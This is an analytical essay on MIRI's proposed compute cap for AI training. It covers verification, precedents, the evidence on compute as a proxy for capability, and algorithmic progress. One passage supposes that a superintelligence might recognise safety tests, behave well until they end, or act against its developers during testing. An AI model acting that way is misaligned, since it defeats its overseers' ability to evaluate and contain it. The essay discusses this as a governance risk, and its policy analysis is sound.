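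Once chips are in declared facilities, inspectors must tell whether they are running an old model, which is legal, or training a new one. One method is to limit the capacity of the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, each group works on its own share of the data, and at every step the groups exchange the resulting changes to the parameters. Groups that only run a finished model hardly need to communicate, so the limit would make large training runs very slow without doing much harm to inference. Scher warns that the method's effectiveness depends on how well developers learn to train over slow connections, and that research on checking chip use is at an early stage. If inspectors could not check what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

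### A hobbyist, a company and an open-weight model

A hobbyist could train a small language model at home on a gaming card without telling anyone, as long as the training stayed within 10^22 FLOP. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware. A card with a third of an H100's speed, running at 35% of its peak, would take about two years and nine months to reach that limit. However, the agreement's separate ban on research into better training methods applies at any scale.

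A more ambitious hobbyist could rent 24 H100s and reach 10^22 FLOP in two weeks. That is less than a fifth of the compute Meta used for Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest language models in common use. The hobbyist would need permission from two governments to reproduce even that model.

A company planning a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the cap and about the size of the larger *Thomson* model, would need 17 days of training on 1,000 H100s at 35% utilisation. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so the compute would cost roughly half a million.

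Before the training run starts, the company must give the technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be at the facility and approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes, so a Chinese official could stop an American company's run and vice versa. The inspectors check that the code uses only methods on the technical body's approved list, and they may not take data or storage devices away. During training, the company may make only small changes that the technical body has agreed to in advance. It must hand over copies of the partly trained model on request and stop if the technical body sees worrying behaviour.

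The training article sets no deadline for the inspectors' answer. In *If Anyone Builds It*, a request counted as approved if the agency didn't answer within 30 days, unless the agency gave notice that it needed longer. Under the November version, a company that gets no answer must wait, perhaps for much longer than the 17 days the training would take. That is a heavy burden for a model that would use less than a third of Qwen3-8B's compute, though a developer of medical software might get the presumption of approval.

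The last case is a developer who wants to improve an existing open-weight model by training it further. Under the draft, all training on a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, so the limit is 10^23 FLOP even if the developer changes the model completely. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so governments can't realistically stop people from using them. The draft is therefore meant only to prevent large modifications.

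How much the limit restricts fine-tuning depends on the model. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning typically takes about 1% of pre-training compute. For gpt-oss-120B that would be 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is legal with the inspectors' approval. For Llama 3.1 405B it would be 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly four times the limit. The largest open models would therefore be the hardest to modify legally, which seems right if they are also the most capable. The limit applies to each run, and the article has no rule for adding successive runs together. A developer might do several runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model, although inspectors who noticed the pattern could refuse to approve the next one.

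### Why the cap lies below existing models

MIRI wants to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe. If anyone knew what level of training compute was dangerous, this aim would support a cap close to that level. Because nobody does, MIRI compares setting the cap to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. In late 2025, MIRI also thought that frontier models might be approaching some of the capabilities it worries about. AI companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and there were anecdotes of models speeding up AI development inside the companies.

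The comparison with the cliff supports a low cap but doesn't establish how low it should be. On MIRI's reasoning, 10^23 would be safer than 10^24, and 10^22 safer still. The reason not to go lower is the value of the models that a lower cap would forbid. MIRI describes this trade-off but doesn't try to quantify it.

MIRI rejects a simpler rule that would set the cap low enough that no new model is ever better than existing ones. Someone mainly worried about job losses might want that rule, since even a small improvement could put people out of work. MIRI aims only to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous systems, and it keeps its cap below today's frontier as a precaution.

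The second reason for the low cap is that MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after it published the draft, and training methods would improve in the meantime. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year and says newer data suggest a faster decline. At threefold a year, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would after two years be as good as a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods, which is more than either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B used. Legal runs would catch up with those two models in about 15 to 18 months. Although the cap is below the compute used for these 2025 models, developers might well be able to match or beat them legally by the time the agreement took effect.

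MIRI acknowledges that a higher cap would be easier to enforce but chose to give this little weight.

### The arms-control precedents

MIRI cites several treaties to show that governments have accepted numerical limits on dangerous technology before. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground. The limit was meant to hinder the development of larger warheads. A number leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "very large weapons". The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and led the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of them. START, the arms-reduction treaty of 1991, required the United States and the Soviet Union each to retire more than four thousand nuclear warheads. MIRI uses the naval treaty and START as precedents for limits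 below what the parties already have.

Those treaties show that rivals can agree on a numerical limit and will sometimes give up things they have already built. As MIRI says, precedent shows that governments can put such a plan into effect, not that it will be effective. Two of the treaties later ran into trouble. The 150-kiloton limit did not formally enter into force until 1990, largely because the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough, and Japan withdrew from the naval treaty in 1936.

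The analogy is also weak for a more basic reason, which is that a kiloton measures destructive power directly and a FLOP does not measure a model's capability. A 150-kiloton bomb built in 1990 was no more powerful than one built in 1974, but the same number of FLOP can train a more capable model as algorithms improve. However, MIRI would ask for less than the naval treaty did in one respect, because companies could keep their existing models in service and would give up only new ones.

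Scher gives further reasons why AI is harder to control than warheads. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. A more capable AI model is generally both more useful and more dangerous, so limiting the danger means giving up more benefits. People also don't yet generally agree that AI is dangerous, as they do about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Much more money is at stake than in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scher puts annual sales of those chemicals at about $10 billion, while NVIDIA's shares were worth $4 trillion when he spoke in August 2025. Comparing annual sales with share value exaggerates the gap, and his own rough guess is that the AI industry is about thirty times larger.

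He thinks an agreement would be easier to reach than one on nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, while a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its makers too. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to sign.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. MIRI cites it in support of introducing the chip rules in stages, starting with the largest data centres. But the 1963 negotiators limited the ban to what they could verify, whereas MIRI's 16-chip threshold is well below the cluster size it thinks inspectors can reliably find.

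### The gamble, and what critics said

MIRI admits that its 10^24 FLOP level is a gamble, but that gamble concerns only the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts. MIRI also describes a second gamble, that secret research will not make 10^22 FLOP enough to train dangerous AI. Inspectors would see the code of any declared run above 10^22 FLOP and could spot a forbidden new method, but they would not review the code of smaller runs. Large hidden clusters would remain a problem even if both gambles succeeded.

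Some of the criticism came from LessWrong, a web forum where people worried about AI risk discuss proposals. A commenter on MIRI's post there pointed out that 10^24 FLOP is far below the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26, and that politicians might dismiss a ban on models that regulators don't consider frontier models. The commenter also thought the existing thresholds reflected political feasibility more than safety analysis, and that regulators' second thoughts about their own rules might strengthen the case for a halt. One of the authors agreed about political feasibility and said the post had concentrated on safety. The comparison understates how strict MIRI's draft is, because the EU's 10^25 is a reporting threshold, and the equivalent in MIRI's draft is 10^22, a thousand times lower.

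Another reader thought that 16 chips was too low a limit for unmonitored clusters and suggested 64. At 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need nearly two thousand years to match the largest known training run, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and no run of that size had yet caused a catastrophe. The disagreement is about how low the training cap should be. If 5 × 10^26 FLOP is safe, a 16-chip limit is far too strict, but with a cap of 10^24 FLOP the limit has to be near 16 to keep a hidden run from reaching the cap in a few months.

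The most damaging objection came from a commenter who thought the cap might be far too high. The commenter argued that it may be possible to build a superintelligence with as little as 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours' work for a single H100. No government could enforce a limit that low, the commenter said, so a plan should not depend on enforcing one. Nobody knows whether the figure is close to right. MIRI concedes that its agreement would not be robust if some approach other than today's deep learning succeeded with far less compute. To address this, it would restrict research as well as training, because it sees no way to monitor consumer computers that would be both effective and acceptable.

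## The argument for capping compute rather than capability

Since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, a limit on what AI systems can do might seem the more natural rule. MIRI agrees that the ideal limit would apply directly to capabilities, and it presents the compute cap as a substitute. The argument for the substitute, which other advocates make in similar form, has four premises:

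1. Nobody can know what a model will be able to do before training it.
2. Once a dangerous model exists, it may be too late to prevent the harm.
3. Training compute tracks capability well enough to stand in for it.
4. Developers can estimate the compute of a run in advance, and outsiders can check it.

The conclusion is that a rule meant to prevent dangerous AI should limit compute.

### 1. Nobody can know a model's capabilities before training it

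If companies could forecast a model's abilities accurately, a treaty could forbid the training runs with dangerous forecasts and allow all the others, whatever their compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurate such forecasts are, using 38 language models with published scores on six tests in areas such as mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted forecasting formulas to the older models, and used the formulas to predict the scores of the best models in the next group.

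Predicting test scores directly from training compute gave a typical error of about 12 percentage points, and predicting them from the release date alone did about as well. The most accurate method estimated a model's general ability from its release date and then its test scores from that ability, with an error of about 8 points. Using compute instead of the date raised the error to more than 10 points. Pimpale and colleagues suspect that the date works well because it reflects better algorithms as well as growing compute. If so, the method would fail under a cap, because compute would stop growing as time passed.

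They also forecast the scores of models that did not yet exist. They had to base these forecasts on release dates because companies no longer publish the training compute of most leading models. In early 2025 they predicted that by January 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The forecast was fairly good: Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, solved about 81% by the company's own count. They were much less sure when agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Their best guess was December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. A ban on training superintelligence depends much more on forecasts of research ability, because AI that can do AI research could speed up its own development.

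Even an accurate forecast of a test score doesn't show what a model can do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench bugs with a simple set of tools and 62% with the best software anyone had built around it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that a single score cannot describe a frontier model, because the result depends on how much compute the model gets at inference and how the test allocates it. Developers may therefore be unsure what a model can do even after training it.

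The best objection is that a capability rule needs no forecast, because a developer could pause the run at intervals, test the partly trained model, and end the run if the model neared a dangerous level of capability. That might work for abilities that grow gradually and that somebody has thought to test. But Heim and Koessler point out that abilities can jump while the loss improves only slowly. Some of these jumps are only apparent, because many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Either way, an inspector watching the scores would get no warning. A partly trained model also hasn't had the post-training that brings out many of its abilities, so tests at that stage would tend to understate the danger.

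### 2. Once a dangerous model exists, it may be too late

Training a large model takes thousands of chips and months of work, but the finished model fits on a hard drive. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would allow outside declared facilities, have enough memory to run it. At 35% of their peak speed, the same chips would need about 217 years to train it. A government that wants to control a model by controlling chips therefore has its best chance before training finishes. After that, anyone who steals or downloads the weights can run the model on equipment that inspectors would struggle to find.

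Critics can reply that the weights do no harm unless someone steals or releases them. A company could train a model in a secure facility, test it there and delete it if it proved dangerous. Heim and Koessler favour a version of this. Because a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take, it can strengthen its security before a large run begins. If the danger is that the model would help terrorists make a weapon, this could work, provided the security holds and the tests are good.

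Testing before release works much less well for the danger that concerns MIRI, which is that a dangerous AI may be impossible to contain once someone has created it. A superintelligence might act against its developers while they were still testing it, or recognise the tests and behave well until they were over. How much this matters depends on how likely a training run is to produce a system that can defeat its makers. Someone who thinks the chance is close to zero has little reason to prevent training, because testing before release would be enough. The other three premises could all be true and still support only a reporting threshold, so the case for a ban depends heavily on this one.

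### 3. Training compute tracks capability well enough

A cap on training compute needs compute to be a rough guide to how capable models can get. Compute can be that guide even though nobody can foresee what a particular model will do, just as an insurer can know that teenage drivers crash more often than their parents without knowing which teenagers will crash.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argues that training compute is a poor guide to capability. Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, lists small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Aya 23 8B, from Hooker's own lab, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. She also tracked the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters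 on a public leaderboard, where their average score rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She attributes these gains to better data and to techniques that add little or no training compute, such as fine-tuning on instructions and learning from the outputs of a stronger model. In her view, no government has given a scientific justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

Her examples compare parameters, which exaggerates the difference in compute. Falcon's makers reported training it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama-3 8B. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the Llama model about 7 × 10^23, a factor of five. The difference is still a problem for MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, which would have forbidden Falcon, the weaker model, and allowed Llama-3 8B.

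In reply to Hooker, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, grants that small models sometimes outperform larger ones but points out that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Heim and Koessler add that, with the same methods and data, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. Llama-3 8B beat Falcon because it came from a different company, seven months later, with better data.

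These replies work better for a reporting threshold than for a ban. A regulator who wants to examine the most capable models will find most of them by looking at the largest runs. A ban also has to ensure that models trained below the limit are safe, so the important question is how capable a model a developer could train within that limit by doing everything well.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, come closest to answering it. They gathered scores for about 7,000 models, released between 2022 and March 2026, on the six tests that Pimpale and colleagues used. Most were post-trained versions of a smaller number of base models. For each test, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. At 10^24 FLOP, this score was 54% on hard mathematics problems, 42% on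 graduate-level science questions and 83% on following instructions.

They then checked whether a curve fitted to one period still held in the next. On four of the six tests it did, with the share of newer models above the curve staying within two percentage points of the intended 2%. More of the newer models than intended scored above the curve in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in following instructions. Most of the periods were only three months long, but the curves also held when the researchers evaluated another 2,400 models released up to March 2026, with mathematics again the main exception.

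Compute predicted the scores of base models much less well, and a base model with more compute often scored lower than one with less, as Hooker's examples would suggest. Scores rose with compute as expected only when Zhang and colleagues looked at the best post-trained versions. Compute seems to set a rough ceiling on ability, and many developers fall well short of it. This is less of a problem for a cap than Hooker's examples suggest, since a model that exceeds the cap but uses its compute inefficiently does no harm by being less capable than expected.

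But the evidence for a ceiling is weaker than it first appears. When Zhang and colleagues drew a flat line for each test, ignoring compute, the calibration error on newer models was 3.6 percentage points. The curve based on compute had an error of 2.2 points, so knowing the compute helped only modestly. The curve also leaves out the top 2% by design, or 140 of 7,000 models, because odd results were so common that the researchers didn't trust the highest scores. A company can ignore these exceptions when planning its budget, but they matter for a treaty meant to stop a single dangerous system. The ceiling also applies only to the methods people used in those years, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of method could raise the whole curve.

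A retest of Hooker's claim about small models found that the result depends on the subject. By the end of the period, the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach about 94% on the hard mathematics problems but only about 52% on MMLU-Pro, an exam that relies more on stored knowledge and on which larger models kept their advantage. If automated AI research depends more on reasoning than on remembering facts, a compute cap may be less effective at preventing it.

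Other gains weaken the link between training compute and capability over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 4 to 20 each year, depending on the family of models used. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that heavy use of compute at inference could raise a model trained below a threshold to the level of one trained above it. MIRI says that compute tracks capability reasonably well, "especially when algorithmic progress is restricted", as it would be under the draft agreement. MIRI's version of the premise would therefore depend partly on the agreement's restrictions on research, and would fail if those restrictions failed.

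Heim and Koessler add that even where compute tracks capability, capability is an imperfect guide to risk. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" but still think it is the best measure available before training starts.

### 4. Developers can estimate compute and outsiders can check it

Hardly anyone disputes that developers can estimate compute in advance, since they have to budget for it. Heim and Koessler calculate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, on the rather optimistic assumption that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour.

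Proponents argue that outsiders can check compliance with a compute cap because few companies make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. Governments can therefore try to track the chips from a few factories to the data centres that use them. Algorithms and data are harder to track because they spread as files. Cloud companies can also confirm how much compute a customer has used without seeing the customer's model or data, whereas inspectors enforcing a capability cap would need access to the model itself.

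Assessments differ on how much of this checking is possible today. Al Ramiah and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that credible mechanisms already existed, although some, particularly changes to the chips themselves, were not ready. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, was less optimistic in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rated 20 possible hardware checks by how close they are to working. The table lists five used for monitoring.

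| Check | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Works now | Misses chips that developers own themselves |
| Software that recognises AI training from a cluster's power and network use | Works now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on customers who rent a lot of compute | Needs some engineering | Customers can split their work among several providers |
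| Measuring a site's power use | Works now for finding large sites | Cannot distinguish AI training from, for example, climate simulation |
| Counters in the chip that record its operations and can stop it at a limit | Needs research | No working prototype |

The software that recognises AI training was 95% accurate in trials covering ten kinds of model, but nobody in those trials was trying to hide their training, and a treaty has to work against people who are. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for power measurements.

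Counters built into chips would be the most useful for a cap because they could measure compute directly. The H100 already counts its operations to help engineers find faults, but its owner can reach those counters through the firmware, so an inspector couldn't trust them. One proposed design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such hardware, and another four years to get enough of it into use. If work began in April 2026, enough would be in use between late 2031 and 2034. By then chip-making may be less concentrated, and any country with its own factories could make chips without counters.

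Ansari finds that the checks an international treaty would need most are generally the least developed. Even under existing law, no government has an independent technical way to verify the compute that companies report.

Advocates can reply that a cap does not have to wait for new chips, because MIRI's draft relies on inspectors in declared data centres. Ansari also thinks hardware only needs to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than make it impossible. Neither inspections nor seals would do much about undeclared clusters, though.

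How scarce and costly the necessary chips are also depends on the level of the cap. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $700 million, which only a handful of companies and governments can afford, while a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, which many universities and mid-sized firms can afford. So a low cap, which MIRI prefers as a safety margin, is also the hardest for outsiders to check.

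### From a filter to a ban

Heim and Koessler accept that compute can be measured in advance, can be checked by outsiders and is linked to capability, but they don't conclude that governments should ban large training runs. They think compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models for regulators to examine more closely. Tests of each model would then determine what its developer must do. Pistillo and colleagues likewise want the threshold to trigger further scrutiny and not to be "an end in and of itself". The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a similar filter in its ecological risk assessments. It first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and studies the site in more detail only if it does.

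They reason that a cruder measure of risk should have less burdensome and less final consequences. They add that, other things being equal, a stricter requirement calls for a higher threshold. MIRI's cap goes against both rules, since it attaches the strictest possible requirement to a crude measure at a low level. They allow some exceptions. Compute alone can trigger precautions if developers can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary, and it can trigger stricter duties if the threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich companies. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP comes closer to meeting the second condition than MIRI's does.

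A false alarm does far more harm under a ban than under a rule that only requires tests, because the harmless model is never trained and nobody can test it to show that the ban was unnecessary. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that, without a ban, 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. Presumably most of them would be harmless.

A simple calculation shows when the price might be worth paying. Let p be the chance that a model above the threshold is dangerous, L the harm a dangerous model would do, and B the benefit of a harmless one. Let d be the chance that tests after training would catch a dangerous model in time. A ban loses (1 − p) × B per model on average, because it forbids the harmless ones. A filter loses p × (1 − d) × L, because some dangerous models get through the tests. (This ignores the cost of the tests.) The ban is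 better when its loss is smaller:

(1 − p) × B < p × (1 − d) × L

Suppose that one model in a hundred is dangerous and that the harm from a dangerous model is 1,000 times the benefit of a harmless one. The ban is then better unless the tests catch more than about 90% of dangerous models in time. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the example shows that someone who agrees with Heim and Koessler about how crude compute is could still favour a ban if, like MIRI, they believe that the possible harm is large enough and that tests after training are likely to fail or come too late.

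A ban must also leave very few dangerous models that developers can train below the cap. A filter misses such models too, but this does much less harm, and its users don't expect it to prevent a catastrophe alone. A ban also gives developers a stronger reason to look for ways to do more with less compute, since that becomes the only legal way to build a better model. So a ban may increase the number of dangerous models that can be trained below the cap unless governments also restrict research.

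### Two hard cases

Suppose several national weather services want to train a forecasting model on satellite and radar records using 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times MIRI's cap. Under a filter, a regulator would see that the model can produce only weather forecasts and let it go ahead. Under MIRI's draft, the weather services would need an exception. They would probably get one, because inspectors could tell from the data that the model would never learn to write code or plan an attack, but they would face paperwork and delay.

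Extra compute can also serve a harmless purpose in a general model, which is a harder problem. Hooker points out that each language a model covers takes additional compute, so a single threshold penalises developers who try to serve many languages. A model that speaks a hundred languages might exceed a cap that an English-only model of the same ability would stay under. Inspectors could not prove from its training data that the model was safe, because it would be as general as any chatbot. Refusing it an exception would hurt speakers of smaller languages most, but granting one might lead other developers to add languages to their training data to qualify for a higher limit.

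A compute cap could also miss a dangerous model trained far below it. Specialised AI tools for biology, such as those that predict protein shapes, generally need about 100 times less compute than general models, according to Heim and Koessler. Such a tool trained with just under 10^22 FLOP could help someone design a more dangerous virus, and under MIRI's draft its developer wouldn't even have to report it. Lowering the general cap to cover it would forbid nearly every new language model, including ones as small as Llama-3.2-1B.

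A separate, lower cap for biological models would also work badly. Training the protein model xTrimoPGLM took six times the 10^23-operation reporting threshold in President Biden's order, yet Hooker saw no sign that models above that threshold were clearly riskier than earlier ones. Developers could also escape the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of their training data. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a suitable measure for these tools, because researchers haven't established scaling laws for them, data quality matters more, and too many laboratories could afford to exceed the threshold.

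MIRI can answer that its cap exists to prevent superintelligence, which a narrow biological tool could never become. Such a tool is dangerous only if someone with a laboratory and bad intentions uses it, and governments can stop that person in other ways, such as controlling access to data on dangerous pathogens and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Governments would need those measures with or without a cap.

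## How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

A fixed cap that keeps dangerous models out of reach when a treaty takes effect will eventually stop doing so, because developers learn each year to train better models with the same number of operations. Published estimates of how fast training efficiency improves range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. A cap might last for several years at the slowest of these rates, but barely one year at the fastest.

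### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed score. If one developer needed 10^24 FLOP to reach a score in 2024 and another needed 2.5 × 10^23 in 2025, the compute needed fell fourfold in a year. The name is a little misleading, because the measure also includes gains from better training data. It excludes cheaper chips, which lower the price of each operation but not the number of operations.

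The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, all scored by their loss on standard collections of text. They began with a scaling law:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the rest are constants. They let each parameter and each token count for more over time, and fitted the growth rates to the data. Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two rates combine into one for compute. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). It therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), which most people round to three.

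*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI published with Google DeepMind researchers in December 2025, uses tests of skill in place of loss. Developers' models usually outgrow a single test within a year or two, so the researchers combined 38 tests into one scale and placed 179 models on it. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. To separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods, they used this equation:

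capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models that differ only in compute. The researchers had enough data on only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

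The result depends heavily on k. A low k means that extra compute improves performance only a little, so better methods must account for more of the improvement. Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives a twentyfold fall in the compute needed each year, while Llama 2's k of 0.20 gives a fourfold one. With the statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean no progress, so the width of the range probably reflects the shortage of data more than real doubt about whether methods improve.

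Scher used a simpler method the same month, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He started with the Intelligence Index, the testing firm Artificial Analysis's average of ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, he plotted the least compute that any developer had yet used to reach it, from March 2023 to September 2025, and fitted a line. Compute fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line. It fell by a factor of 57 a year in an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most, which he rounded to 60.

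Some of Scher's lines are unreliable. One falls by a factor of 30,000 a year and another by only two. The steepest is for a level that Grok 3 reached first, using an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, but algorithms had not improved that much in a week. The line stayed very steep when Scher excluded Grok 3. Still, he does not fully trust his headline figure and instead estimates a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

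A direct comparison of two Alibaba models shows how better algorithms weaken a fixed cap. Training Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost eight times MIRI's proposed cap. Seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took about a tenth as much compute and would fit under the cap. It scored higher than the older model when it reasoned at length before answering. Qwen3-30B-A3B costs more to run because it writes many more tokens per answer, and without the extra reasoning and post-training the two models are about equal.

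### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached. Ho and colleagues, and the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, come closer to measuring how much the leaders advance because of better methods. Catching up is easier because followers know that the goal is possible, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out models known to have learned from a stronger one, while Scher counts them because in practice developers will use whatever models exist.

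Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the test used. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes progress look slow, since early developers could reach it just by adding compute, while a hard target makes it look fast, because early methods might have needed an almost unlimited amount. Scher's index also favours recent models because it gives a lot of weight to tasks such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023.

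Ho and colleagues counted only improvements in pre-training. Much of the recent improvement came afterwards, through instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning. On tests of mathematics and graduate-level science, the first reasoning models seem to have improved about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. Both later studies capture some of these gains in their scores but have little data on the compute used to achieve them, so they understate the compute used in the final training run.

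Several rougher estimates agree with the lower figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a 2025 guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a study of the falling cost of running models that found about threefold. But even a critic who argued with Scher on LessWrong agreed that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by more than threefold a year. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 a developer would need only 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took 3.8 × 10^24. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23. If either prediction was right, a developer can now match that model with less than a third of the compute that MIRI's cap allows.

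Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed all these figures in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". One critic had shown that his 2024 method, which treats all laboratories as equally skilled at any date, could overstate the growth rate by up to a factor of nine. A recalculation with newer data had also widened that study's interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is tenfold growth a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

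Which rate of algorithmic progress applies during a pause depends on the capability. Developers could quickly catch up with the models that existed when the ban began, since most proposals would let people go on using them. But under a strict cap, nobody would be training larger models for others to copy, so developers would have to work out for themselves how to reach capabilities that no model yet has. The slower rates are therefore probably a better guide to when superintelligence might fit under the cap.

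### How long a cap lasts

Suppose that a dangerous capability would take C FLOP to train with today's methods, that the need falls by a factor of g each year, and that the cap is K. After t years, the need is C / g^t. It has fallen to the level of the cap when C / g^t = K, which gives:

t = ln(C/K) / ln(g)

Nobody knows C for any capability that would justify a ban. The table assumes 10^26 FLOP as an illustration. Training Grok 4 took about five times that, so under this assumption a leading company could already build the dangerous system if it used the best current methods. The columns show how many years it would take until the system could be trained under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP and under 10^22 FLOP, the level below which MIRI would not monitor training.

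| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Source of the rate | Years until it fits under 10^24 | Years until it fits under 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The delay depends only on the ratio of C to K, so the right-hand column also shows how long a cap of 10^24 would hold back a capability that needs 10^28. Each extra factor of ten between C and K adds 2.1 years at threefold annual progress, one year at tenfold and less than seven months at sixtyfold, which is the argument for starting with a low cap. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 is above the assumed C, so it would not delay the system at all, and his plan would have to rely on its licensing rules.

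*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes two ways a cap can fail. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls below the cap, a company can train it legally in a monitored data centre, though inspectors would know about the run and could refuse it under MIRI's draft. If the compute needed falls far enough, people can train the model on clusters that no inspector knows about. At 10^22 FLOP, the 16 H100s that MIRI would leave undeclared could train it in about a week at full speed.

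If the compute needed to train the model fell tenfold a year, it would reach 10^21 FLOP one year later. A gaming card a third as fast as an H100, running at full speed, could then train the model in about five weeks. Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer card were enough.

### Sudden jumps

The formula is based on steady improvement, but a single invention can save as much compute as years of small refinements. Ho and colleagues compared about 100 transformers with 127 models of other designs and estimated that a transformer needed 7.2 times less compute to reach the same loss, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The 7.2-fold saving equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Other researchers found that a transformer matched a 2014 design on one translation test using 61 times less compute.

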